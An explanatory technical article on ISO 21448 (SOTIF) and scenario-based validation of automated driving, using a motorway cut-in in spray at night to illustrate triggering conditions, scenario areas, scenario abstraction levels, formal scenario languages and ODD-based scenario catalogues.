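# Scenario-based validation of automated driving under ISO 21448 (SOTIF): how scenario classes structure the test space

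## What does ISO 21448 cover that ISO 26262 does not?

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles whose driver assistance or automated driving can be dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a car with no faulty parts, running its software exactly as written, can still brake too late because its camera sees poorly in some kinds of weather or because nobody specified what the car should do in that situation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the standard in June 2022 under the title *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Safety of the intended functionality, usually shortened to SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards with such causes. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

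Traffic produces more situations than anyone could list or drive through. Engineers therefore describe them as scenarios, group these into classes, test within each class, and use the results to argue how much risk remains.

### A motorway function and a car that cuts in

The engineering association SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and ISO (2022) adopts this ranking. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with or takes over steering and speed while the driver watches the road. From Level 3 up, the system also watches the road, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system still relies on a "fallback-ready user", a person who may do something else but must be able to take over in time. A Level 4 system handles its own fallback within limited conditions, and a Level 5 system does so without those limits.

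Those limits form the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a function is meant to work. For example, the ODD of a Level 3 function that keeps a car in its lane on the motorway at up to 130 km/h might include darkness and moderate rain but exclude snow. The ODD also includes the car's own state, such as its speed and what its sensors can perceive.

In a cut-in, an ordinary event in motorway driving, another car overtakes the ego vehicle (the car with the function under study) on the left and moves into the gap ahead. A scene is a snapshot of everything around the ego vehicle at one moment, including the road, the weather, the light and the relative positions of other vehicles. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, beginning with an initial scene and shaped by actions and events. For example, a cut-in scenario can begin with a scene in which the other car is alongside,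 after which it drifts over the lane marking and brakes ten metres ahead.

### Faults and insufficiencies

If the ego vehicle's camera loses power just as the other car moves across, that is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour", which means a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether someone can still control it. The rating determines an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with stricter requirements at higher levels. For the camera, the remedy might be a second power supply, or a monitor that detects the loss and hands over to the driver.

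Suppose instead that the camera is working properly, the road is wet and it is night. Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021), in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, staged this cut-in with a spray machine strapped to the overtaking car. With the test car at 60 km/h and the other at 70, spray blocked the camera's view for three to four seconds, even with the wipers running. A human observer judged the view blocked when the images were no longer good enough to steer by. The detection software found the other car reliably by day, but at night it often missed it at distances of 8 to 16 metres. In a standing test at 10 metres with the wipers on, the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1, was 0.71 by day, 0.29 at night and 0.04 at night with the other car's brake lights lit. In clear conditions it never fell below 0.93. Of two lidars, which measure distance with laser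 light, one stopped detecting the car because of a film of water. The other threw the water off by spinning and continued to detect the car, but its software also reported nonexistent objects in the spray. The spray had no noticeable effect on the radar.

No component failed in these tests. The results do not apply directly to 130 km/h, since the test car never drove faster than 80 km/h. The spray tail grew from 13.5 metres at 60 km/h to 22 metres at 100 km/h, but a car that overtakes with a larger speed difference gets clear sooner. At a difference of 20 km/h, the blockage lasted only about a second. Detection software has improved since 2021, though it can only partly compensate for water on the windscreen.

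ISO 26262 gives engineers little help with such a case because, as ISO puts it, the series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The first edition, ISO (2011), expressly excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, giving adaptive cruise control as one example. ISO 26262 ties a hazard to the "malfunctioning" behaviour of the item under development, whereas ISO 21448 ties it to the "hazardous" behaviour of the whole vehicle.

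The line between the two is less sharp than the camera example suggests. A gap in a specification looks much like a systematic fault, a mistake built into every copy of a product, and ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies that way. It keeps them apart because they need different measures. Several causes also fall under both standards, or under neither:

| Cause of the hazardous event | Example on the motorway | Where it belongs |
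|---|---|---|
| Electrical or electronic fault | The camera loses power | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including that of AI algorithms | A healthy camera misses a car in spray | ISO 21448 |
| Confusing controls or displays | The driver thinks the function is on when it is off | ISO 21448 and a European statement of principles |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | The driver switches the function on in a town | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
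| Attack on a security weakness | An intruder sends false commands | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| The sensor technology itself | A lidar beam injures an eye | Product standards such as IEC 60825 |

Newer documents supplement ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as tailoring and extending both standards for components that use artificial intelligence. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places ISO 34502, which provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, alongside them.

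Both standards concentrate on physical injury, mostly from crashes, so some dangers fit neither well. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point to the San Francisco fire department, which reported 74 incidents of driverless taxis interfering with its work. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may have avoided a crash, and nobody has definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but the delay puts people at risk. Koopman and Widen also object that definitions which confine safety to the ODD leave open who keeps the vehicle inside it when there is no driver. The objection is weaker for a Level 3 function, which has a person to fall back on, but it still applies because the function has to recognise that the rain has become too heavy before it can call for the driver.

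### How the standard came about

Work on SOTIF had begun by early 2017, since *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262* (Griessnig and Schnellbach, 2017) cites a working draft dated 24 February of that year. ISO first published the results in 2019 as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a publicly available specification, which is a provisional kind of ISO document. It was intended mainly for emergency braking and Level 1 and 2 driver assistance. Developers could consider it for higher levels of automation, but might need additional measures.

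The full standard, published in June 2022, extends to all levels of driving automation, so it is the first version that applies fully to a Level 3 motorway function. It also revises the definitions to clarify how hazards arise and adds a clause on what manufacturers do once customers are driving the cars.

The revision of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, and the ISO working group on functional safety is responsible for it, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The group began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, where the scope is unchanged from 2022. The 2022 edition therefore remains in force. ISO 26262 is also being revised, so the boundary between the two standards could still change.

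### From a triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 distinguishes two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the developers wrote down. The motorway function would have one if it were specified to react to another car only after that car's centre had crossed the lane marking, which is too late in a tight cut-in. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or, in the spray tests, a camera's view through water.

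A functional insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of the scenario that sets off the system's reaction, and it can be a combination of circumstances that build up gradually. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This limit never matters on a straight road, but on a curve the radar is late to detect a slower car ahead.

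In the cut-in, the triggering condition is spray at night. It activates the camera's limit, and the camera's software reports no car. ISO calls this wrong output of a single element an output insufficiency. If the ego vehicle then fails to brake, that is hazardous behaviour, a term that includes failing to act. Harm still requires more: the other car has to be close enough and slow enough, and nobody must regain control in time. (The definitions behind this chain partly refer to one another in a circle, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out.)

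In the spray tests, the radar detected the car throughout, so whether the ego vehicle brakes depends on the software that combines the sensor data. If that software accepts the radar detection, the camera's missed detection does no harm. If it discards objects that only the radar reports, perhaps to avoid braking for metal signs, two weaknesses that look harmless separately combine to cause dangerous behaviour. ISO 21448 calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, and it is a good reason to test the combined system as well as each sensor.

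Misuse can contribute to harm at two points in the chain of events. A driver who switches on the motorway function in a town commits direct misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep commits indirect misuse, which does not cause the missed detection but leaves the driver unable to deal with its consequences.

The same distinction between specification and performance explains why engineers need both verification and validation. *Verification*, an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines the term as confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. A function that waits for the other car's centre to cross the line, as its specification requires, passes verification. Only validation can show that the specification itself is wrong. In the SOTIF sense, validation is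 assurance, from examination and tests, that the function will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, for instance no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. A validation target is a value used to argue that the function meets that criterion.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, such as a cut-in on a dry day with a generous gap. Area 2 holds known hazardous scenarios, such as the cut-in in spray once someone has found that the function mishandles it. Area 3 holds unknown hazardous scenarios,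 and Area 4 holds unknown scenarios that are not hazardous.

Area 3 scenarios can be identified only in hindsight. A likely example from Koopman and Widen's collection of incidents is a driverless taxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked its front half, ignored its rear half and drove into the rear half. After such a crash, the scenario is known and moves from Area 3 to Area 2. If the developers then change the software so that the car handles the scenario safely, it moves to Area 1. Scenarios change area when people learn about them or change the system, and a software update can also make a safe scenario hazardous.

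The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3, by different means. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and reduce it by modifying the function. For unknown scenarios, they must use statistical testing to show that the risk is low enough.

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, though, not their risk. Suppose a team removes ninety hazardous scenarios that each occur once in ten million kilometres, but leaves one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. If all are equally severe, the remaining scenario carries more risk than the other ninety combined, because it occurs ten times per million kilometres and they occur nine times in total. The number of solved scenarios is therefore poor evidence of safety unless someone also knows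 how often each occurs and how severe the harm could be.

### Clauses 5 to 13

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the nine clauses that form the working part of the standard. Developers specify and design the function (Clause 5), identify its hazards and set acceptance criteria (Clause 6), and search for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them (Clause 7). If the result is not acceptable, they modify the function, for example by improving a sensor or lowering the permitted speed in rain, and start again from the specification (Clause 8). Otherwise, they draw up a verification and validation strategy (Clause 9), then evaluate the known scenarios (Clause 10) and the unknown ones (Clause 11). They review all the evidence and recommend for or against release (Clause 12). After release, they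 monitor the cars on the road using a process they must define beforehand (Clause 13).

Scenarios matter most in Clauses 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11. Reichenbächer and colleagues interpret Clause 6 as requiring any argument that relies on a scenario being rare to account for any statistical link between that scenario and the triggering condition. For example, a car that cuts in brings spray with it, so multiplying the frequencies of cut-ins and spray as if they were independent would understate the danger. The strategy under Clause 9 must provide "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space". Clause 10 calls for knowledge of how probable the known hazardous scenarios are, and Clause 11 calls for tests that fairly represent the possible scenarios. Under Clause 13, new scenarios come from the field, including those in which the driver unexpectedly took over.

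## What is a scenario class, and how is one written down?

A scenario class is a set of concrete scenarios that fit one shared description. For example, "A car cuts in from the left on a motorway" describes a class whose members differ in speed, gap, weather and much else. Even if only the gap varied, the class would have infinitely many members, so engineers test a limited number and draw a conclusion about the rest.

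### When one test can stand for others

That conclusion is sound only if the function behaves the same way across the class. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) defines this condition precisely. Given a set of properties, such as that the ego vehicle never touches another car, two runs are equivalent if they satisfy exactly the same properties. Two scenario descriptions are equivalent if, in identical surroundings, they always lead to equivalent runs, so one test would be enough for a whole class of equivalent descriptions.

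Whether two scenarios are equivalent depends on how the driving function behaves, which is what the engineers are trying to find out. Cut-ins with gaps of 20 and 25 metres may be equivalent for one software version but not for the next. A class defined before testing is therefore a hypothesis about the function, and the engineers need evidence to support it.

*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) lists sixteen conditions that scenario-based testing depends on. The one that matters most for grouping scenarios is smoothness, which means that a slight change in a scenario's parameters only slightly changes the property of interest, such as how close two cars come to each other. Where smoothness holds, engineers can extend the result of one test to similar scenarios and follow a trend towards more difficult cases.

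A small change in the gap between the vehicles changes the required braking only slightly. Suppose the other car moves in 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and then holds a speed 20 km/h lower. If the ego vehicle begins to brake half a second later, it needs a steady deceleration of 0.90 m/s² to avoid contact. With a gap of 19 metres it needs 0.95 m/s², so a test at 20 metres is a good guide to the outcome at 19.

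Perception can break this pattern. With the same speeds and gap as before, if spray hides the car from the camera for 3.3 seconds and no other sensor makes up for it, the ego vehicle has to brake at 9.3 m/s², more than tyres can deliver on a wet road. Blockages in the spray tests by Walz and colleagues lasted about as long, though at lower speeds. Neurohr and colleagues point out that machine-learning software can misclassify its input after a minor change, so nobody can assume smoothness where such software processes the sensor data. Adding influences such as spray and darkness to the class description helps, but it covers only those that somebody has thought of.

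The other conditions concern the work before and after a test. Scenario descriptions must be precise enough that no information is lost between the writer and the simulator. Experts who define classes cannot guarantee that they have thought of everything, and recorded traffic shows only what the chosen sensors captured in the chosen places. Testing only a few values from a continuous range may miss a rare but dangerous combination. The simulation must be valid, the statistics must be sound, and the scheme must adapt as traffic changes. Neurohr and colleagues leave open how to produce evidence that these conditions are met.

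They also warn that dividing the scenario space into classes does not in itself reduce testing, since the classes together still cover the whole space. Testing effort falls when someone can justify leaving a class out. For example, the developers of the motorway function could leave out snow if the function's ODD excludes it.

### The cut-in written four ways

People need different things from a scenario at different stages of development. Experts who look for hazards need ordinary language, engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and testers need one fixed value for each quantity so they can repeat a test. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, concluded that no single form could serve all three groups, and proposed functional, logical and concrete scenarios. In 2021, other researchers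 added a fourth level, the abstract scenario, between functional and logical.

Here is the cut-in at each level, with illustrative numbers. The speed difference is the other car's speed minus the ego vehicle's. Both the speed difference and the gap are the values when the other car crosses the lane marking.

| Level | The cut-in at this level |
|---|---|
| Functional: words | On a motorway, a car in the lane to the left moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short distance ahead. |
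| Abstract: formal constraints | The other car is in the adjacent left lane; later it is partly in the ego lane; later still it is fully in the ego lane, directly ahead and within distance *d*. |
| Logical: parameter ranges | Own speed 80 to 130 km/h; speed difference −30 to +10 km/h; gap 10 to 60 m; lateral speed 0.5 to 2.0 m/s. |
| Concrete: fixed values | Own speed 120 km/h; speed difference −20 km/h; gap 20 m; lateral speed 1.0 m/s. |

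The abstract row follows a pattern from Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, who formalise a cut-in from the right as three events. They use linear temporal logic, a notation for the order in which things happen, with operators such as "eventually". If A, B and C are the three conditions in the table, a simple formula for the whole cut-in is:

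```
A and eventually (B and eventually C)
```

This formula fixes the order of events but not their timing. Signal temporal logic, a related notation for measured quantities, adds time limits. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) specifies a cut-in in which the other car's sideways offset from the ego vehicle's lane must fall below 0.5 metres at some moment between one and four seconds after the start and stay below that for 0.8 seconds. The gap after the cut-in must be between 1 and 15 metres.

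That gap applies to an ego vehicle that has not reacted. Ramdhan and colleagues begin with a sentence describing a cut-in that ends in a near collision. This works well for finding dangerous moments in recordings, but it would be a mistake to define a class for testing this way. A function that brakes early prevents the near collision, which takes the scenario out of the class, so only the cases where the function performed poorly would remain. A class for testing should describe the situation the function faces, and the pass criterion should cover how it responds.

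To turn a verbal description into parameter ranges, someone has to attach parameters to every term. In an example from Menzel and colleagues, a car follows a truck through a motorway bend. They give the bend a radius and each lane a width, and they define "follows" as the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. They add that a realistic description would need many more parameters, such as the truck's dimensions and weight. For the cut-in, somebody must decide that "a short distance" means at most 60 metres. Somebody has also chosen, perhaps without noticing, to leave out the other car's braking after the cut-in as a parameter.

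Engineers can run only a concrete scenario, such as the one above, in which the cars would touch after 3.6 seconds if neither changed speed. To make it a test case, they must add the function's expected behaviour and the equipment on which they will run the test.

### The formal definitions

The levels were originally defined in words, and people applied the definitions differently. For instance, it was unclear whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or also everything that follows. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the wording for three of the levels with mathematics and leaves functional scenarios in natural language.

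A concrete scenario is a map C: T → S, which assigns a scene from the set S to each moment in the time interval T. The map must be piecewise continuous, a condition meant to rule out invalid scenarios. In their example, a scene contains only the position and velocity of one road user, who starts at (−50, 100) and moves at a constant velocity of (10, −5) for 20 units of time. The concrete scenario is then

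```
C(t) = (−50 + 10t, 100 − 5t, 10, −5)
```

and it ends at the position (150, 0).

Such a map describes a complete course of events, including the path of the ego vehicle. A tester cannot prescribe that path, because the function under test determines it. Neurohr and colleagues therefore define a second kind of concrete scenario, called "attribute-level", which fixes the starting scene but leaves open the models that determine how all road users move. Once the tester supplies deterministic models, exactly one course of events follows. The concrete cut-in in the table is of this kind, so its four values may lead to gentle braking with one version of the software and to a crash with another.

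A logical scenario is a map L: X → 𝒞 from a parameter space X to the set 𝒞 of concrete scenarios. For the cut-in, X is a four-dimensional box with one side for each parameter range, and L maps the point (120, −20, 20, 1.0) to the concrete scenario in the table. The class is the set of concrete scenarios that L assigns to the points in X.

An abstract scenario is a formula in a temporal logic, combined with a world model that describes how the road users can behave. Its class is the set of all concrete scenarios that satisfy both. In the example with one road user, the formula requires the road user to start at (−50, 100) and eventually either reach (150, 0) with unchanged velocity or stop at (0, 0). Scenario C belongs to this class because its road user reaches (150, 0). The class also includes every scenario in which the road user stops at (0, 0), whatever route it takes.

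Each choice of parameter values in a logical scenario produces one scenario. An abstract scenario states the conditions a scenario must meet to belong to the class, but not how to produce one. Most of the practical differences between the two follow from this.

### Ranges compared with formulas

In principle, formulas can express more than logical scenarios can. Neurohr and colleagues sketch a proof using a formula that makes a scenario branch in two at every instant of continuous time. There are then as many possible paths as functions that assign 0 or 1 to every real number, and there are more such functions than real numbers. A logical scenario has finitely many real-valued parameters, so it cannot give each path its own combination of parameter values. Neurohr and colleagues also show that any logical scenario can be written as a formula, in a suitable logic, that admits exactly the same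 scenarios.

No road user moves in this way, and Neurohr and colleagues consider the two forms equally expressive for practical purposes. The proof fails if time advances in steps, as it does in simulations and recordings. Even in continuous time the argument is doubtful, because their definition requires paths to be piecewise continuous, and a path that can switch at every instant is not. If a scene consists of finitely many real numbers, there are only as many piecewise continuous paths as real numbers.

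A more practical difference is the effort of writing a class down. A car that can either hold its speed or brake at each of twenty steps can behave in more than a million ways (2²⁰), and one short formula covers them all. Neurohr and colleagues show that a logical scenario for such a class needs either a parameter space or a number of models that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

In their traffic example, three cars overtake a slow tractor on a rural road while two cars approach from the other direction. The formula describes the situation before and after the overtaking, but not what happens in between. The three cars can overtake in 6 orders and end up in 6 orders, and the oncoming cars can pass before, between or after them in 10 ways. That makes 360 combinations without varying speeds or distances, and a logical scenario would have to encode each of them in its parameters.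 A single car cutting in on a motorway has few such combinations, so four parameter ranges describe it well. The advantage of formulas grows when the surrounding cars also change lanes.

This complexity also affects how engineers generate concrete scenarios to run. To sample a logical scenario, a program draws a value from each range, and it can produce thousands of concrete scenarios in seconds. Sampling an abstract scenario requires solving a system of constraints. For some logics, no algorithm can always do this, so tools support only simpler logics.

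*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that turns scenario descriptions into simulations. The tool searches for a rough plan on a grid with cells one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner then converts the plan into driveable paths, and a monitor rejects any result that breaks the original description. The tool generated ten simulations from each of seven descriptions, mostly of overtaking and lane changes. All seventy simulations satisfied their description, and most descriptions took only minutes to process.

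However, these simulations were very similar because the solver tended to change only the last step of its previous plan. Bartocci and colleagues then chose the starting distances and other values at random before each search, making fifty attempts per description. This increased the variety, but some attempts did not satisfy the description or ran out of time. Overtaking a car that had to keep its lane was especially difficult. The tool also starts every vehicle from a standstill, which is awkward for a cut-in at 120 km/h. The experiment suggests that it works best to define the class with a formula and use ranges to provide variety.

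Monitoring reverses the task by checking whether a recorded drive belongs to the class. A formula suits this well because a program can check it against the recording step by step. Ramdhan and colleagues checked 850 drives of 15 seconds each, using a program that turned every camera frame into a graph of objects and their relations, then checked the sequence of graphs against a formula. For each match, it reported the beginning, the end and the road user involved. Accuracy was high when they added map data and measured positions to the camera images, and most of the remaining errors came from faulty object tracking.

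Monitoring with a logical scenario means working backwards from a course of events to the parameter values that would produce it. This is simple when, for example, the car moves at a constant speed between 1 and 3 and the recording shows the position 2t, so the speed must be 2. But it is very difficult for a human driver if nobody knows what model the driver follows. Neurohr and colleagues therefore call logical scenarios unsuitable for monitoring, though engineers often build them from recorded data.

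### OpenSCENARIO XML and DSL

The standards body ASAM publishes two languages for writing machine-readable scenarios. One of them, OpenSCENARIO XML, is a file format in which the author tells the simulator what to do and when. Each file is organised as a storyboard, with stories that contain acts and manoeuvres. A trigger starts an event when a condition becomes true, and the event causes an action. For the cut-in, the condition might be that the other car is 20 metres ahead, and the action might be a lane change to the right.

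By itself, such a file describes a concrete scenario. A second file, explained in ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file*, turns it into a logical scenario by replacing fixed values with lists, ranges with step widths, or probability distributions. If several parameters have lists or ranges, every combination of their values produces a concrete scenario. Steps of 10 km/h for both speeds, 10 metres for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the lateral speed would turn the illustrative cut-in into 6 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 720 concrete scenarios. According to Neurohr and colleagues, a car manufacturer has used the format to write logical scenarios derived from UN Regulation No. 157 for an automated lane-keeping system.

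Combining every parameter value with every other can produce combinations that make no sense. In an example from ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction*, a car drives for 24 seconds, starting at up to 20 km/h and finishing at up to 80 km/h. Its permitted positions let it cover as little as 90 metres, but a car that accelerates steadily from 20 to 80 km/h in that time covers 333 metres. The definition by Menzel and colleagues allows conditions that link parameters, such as requiring an overtaking car to be the faster one. Practitioners made little use of these conditions, so the XML standard did not adopt them, but it lets authors list complete sets of values that belong together.

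OpenSCENARIO DSL, released in 2022, describes scenarios as constraints. An author can write that an emergency vehicle cuts in on any road with at least two lanes, and a tool then finds a road, a vehicle and a path. The DSL can also express logical and concrete scenarios, since a range or a fixed value is a tighter constraint. ASAM's *Annex C* shows how to write the XML format's parameter lists and ranges as DSL constraints. The XML format covers the concrete and logical levels, while the DSL also covers the abstract level.

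ASAM states that nobody can convert an abstract scenario into a finite set of logical ones. One reason is that the values depend on one another. The distance available for a cut-in, for example, depends on the stretch of road, so each location may need its own ranges. This is a stronger reason than the one ASAM gives, that any map offers endless locations and speeds, because a single range already contains infinitely many values.

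People can read a scenario differently even when it is written in a formal language. In ASAM's example, the code requires at least two lanes and sets the side of the cut-in to "right", but the explanation beneath it describes a road with more than two lanes and a cut-in from the left. A simulator would follow the code, while an engineer reviewing the test plan might rely on the explanation.

ASAM's *B.8 Workflows for safety engineers* uses a cut-in to show how the levels connect to SOTIF analysis. An engineer starts with a fragment in which another car overtakes, merges at a short distance and brakes hard. If a truck or a motorcycle could have the same effect, the engineer removes the word "car". The engineer then adds the context, such as a motorway at medium speed with reduced visibility, and writes a separate condition that signals danger during the simulation, such as a distance of less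 than 1 metre at more than 10 km/h. This correctly keeps the danger out of the class definition. Finally, the engineer writes a logical scenario, finds out which parameters matter, and fixes values for the concrete scenarios.

### Classes defined by tags

Writing formulas and ranges for every kind of traffic is laborious. A simpler approach is to tag each scenario with keywords and define a class by the tags its members share. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2020) defines a scenario as a quantitative description and a scenario category as a qualitative description that covers many scenarios. The category "cut-in", for example, covers the concrete scenario in the table and many others.

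Some tags have to change during the scenario. For a cut-in where two lanes merge, *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) gives the other road user three constant tags: "vehicle", "changing lane" and "driving forward". A fourth tag changes from "no leader" to "leader" because the other vehicle ends up directly in front of the ego vehicle. The tags don't specify the direction of the lane change, so the category includes cut-ins from both sides.

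ISO 34504 (*Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Scenario categorization*, 2024) adopts this approach for Levels 3 to 5. It provides tags for road users, scenery, the environment, additional information and the intended use of the test. Its tags could describe the motorway cut-in as a passenger car that starts in the adjacent lane to the left, changes lane to the right and has "leading" as its final role. A category places no restriction on topics it has no tag for, such as the weather, so adding a tag either narrows the category or leaves it unchanged. The tags form trees, so an engineer can choose "vehicle" for a broad category or "truck" for a narrower one.

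The simplicity of tags makes them less precise, so two companies can use identical tags and still sort the same recording differently. ISO illustrates this with a bus and six cars at different positions around it. One car is clearly in front of the bus and one clearly is not, but the answer for the other four depends on whether one compares front bumpers, rear bumpers or centres. The standard also lets users define "faster", which they might apply to any higher speed or only to a difference of more than 1 m/s that lasts at least a second.

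Categories in ISO 34504 may overlap. A cut-in on an afternoon with heavy rain belongs to "daytime", to "heavy rain" and to the category that requires both tags. Even tags on the same level of a tree can apply to the same scenario, partly because conditions can change during it. De Gelder and Op den Camp give the example of a traffic light that turns from green to amber, so that both tags apply.

Overlapping categories are useful for searching a database, since an engineer can retrieve every scenario with rain and later every scenario with a lane change. But adding them up counts some scenarios twice. Suppose a fleet records 100 cut-ins, of which 70 happen in daytime, 20 in heavy rain and 15 in both. Adding the two categories gives 90, but they contain only 75 different cut-ins. The same double counting would distort a total of accident rates, so any calculation that sums over classes needs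 classes that do not overlap.

Some schemes avoid the problem from the start. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) also defines classes by tags, but treats tags on the same layer as mutually exclusive. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) defines a class by the exact combination of features that are present and absent, so every recorded stretch of driving falls into only one class. With *n* independent features there are 2ⁿ classes, so three features give 8 and twenty give more than a million. The trees in this scheme account for dependencies between features, which reduce the number of classes. For example, if overtaking requires more than one lane, no class can combine it with a single-lane road. Even so, adding a feature to make the classes more uniform can double their number, which leaves fewer recordings and tests for each.

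## How are the scenario classes for a driving function chosen?

Developers usually begin with the function's ODD. They list the conditions in it and the actions that the ego vehicle and other road users can take there, then combine the two lists and remove combinations that cannot happen. The remaining combinations form a catalogue of scenario classes.

### From the ODD to a catalogue

ISO 34503, a standard from 2023, gives developers a common vocabulary for the conditions. It sorts ODD attributes under scenery (such as road type and number of lanes), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (the other traffic and the ego vehicle itself). Suppose the developers of the motorway function pick four features of the surroundings and nine manoeuvres:

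| Feature | Values | Classes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Road geometry | Straight, bend, entry, exit | 4 |
| Lanes in each direction | Two, three, four | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog, snow | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| Light | Day, twilight, night | 48 × 3 = 144 |
| Manoeuvre | Nine, listed below | 144 × 9 = 1,296 |

In each of the nine manoeuvres, the ego vehicle keeps its lane while one other vehicle cuts in from the left, cuts in from the right, cuts out (leaves the lane ahead), brakes ahead, drives slowly ahead, stands still ahead, drives alongside, drifts towards the ego lane, or closes in from behind. The cut-in from the left alone has 144 classes, one for each combination of surroundings.

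Snow lies outside the function's ODD, so excluding it removes 324 classes and leaves 972, although testers must still check whether the function detects when snow begins. Other exclusions are less effective. A car cannot cut in from the left when the ego vehicle is in the leftmost lane, but the catalogue does not specify the ego vehicle's lane. Adding this information replaces the three lane counts with nine lane positions and triples the total to 2,916. Excluding the impossible cut-ins then removes only 108 classes.

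Recorded traffic is scarcer than computing time, which is rarely the obstacle. If each of the 972 classes needed 720 concrete scenarios, as many as the earlier cut-in grid had, and each scenario ran for a minute, one simulator would need 486 days and a hundred would need about five. Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 cut-ins, of which 1 per cent happened in fog, 20 per cent at night and 5 per cent near an exit. If these conditions were independent, only ten cut-ins would combine all three, too few to estimate how fast cars move or what gaps they leave when cutting in under those conditions.

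Developers can slow the growth by testing only selected combinations, or by making a condition a parameter within a class, such as a range of rainfall. A parameter suits a condition whose effect builds up gradually, but it can hide a sudden change, such as the point at which spray blinds the camera. The *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) recommends that developers describe rain by its physical effects, such as weaker sensor signals and less grip, because "rain" is too vague a term for an automated system. Developers can then test one cause in place of others that disturb a sensor in the same way, provided that the one tested is at least as severe as anything in the ODD.

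### The six-layer model

Whoever lists the conditions can easily forget a whole subject, such as roadworks. The six-layer model guards against this by dividing the driving environment into six headings. It became widely known through PEGASUS, a German research project that began in 2016 and concentrated on a Level 3 motorway function much like the one in this example. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, list the layers, which the table applies to the cut-in:

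| Layer | In the cut-in |
|---|---|
| 1. Road geometry | Three lanes, straight |
| 2. Road furniture and rules | Crash barriers, a speed limit of 130 km/h |
| 3. Temporary modifications | None, or roadworks that narrow the lanes |
| 4. Moving objects | The ego vehicle and the car that cuts in |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Night, rain, a wet surface |
| 6. Digital information | Map data, radioed traffic warnings |

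PEGASUS combined this kind of description with measurements. According to JAMA, the project sorted observed traffic and crash data into structured scenarios and stored them in a database. Motorways suit this scheme because layer 1 contains no crossroads and layer 4 consists almost entirely of vehicles travelling in the same direction. Researchers published an urban traffic version of the model in 2021.

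The layers help people describe a scenario, but a hazard can arise from a combination of elements in different layers. Spray, for example, needs a wet surface from layer 5 and a moving car from layer 4, so an analyst who works through the layers one at a time may list "rain" and "car" but not "spray". Combining the layers puts rain and the car in the same scenario, but someone still has to recognise that together they produce spray.

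Shinde and colleagues, who work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, use the layers to build a catalogue from the tasks that the vehicle must master. Their taxonomy has 21 behaviours: eight for motorways, eight for cities and five for freight hubs, where trucks queue and dock. The motorway behaviours include keeping the lane, keeping a following distance, emergency braking and responding to a cut-in. A behaviour *b* and a set of conditions ω, with values from all six layers, together define a family of scenarios:

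```
S(b, ω) = b ⊗ ω
```

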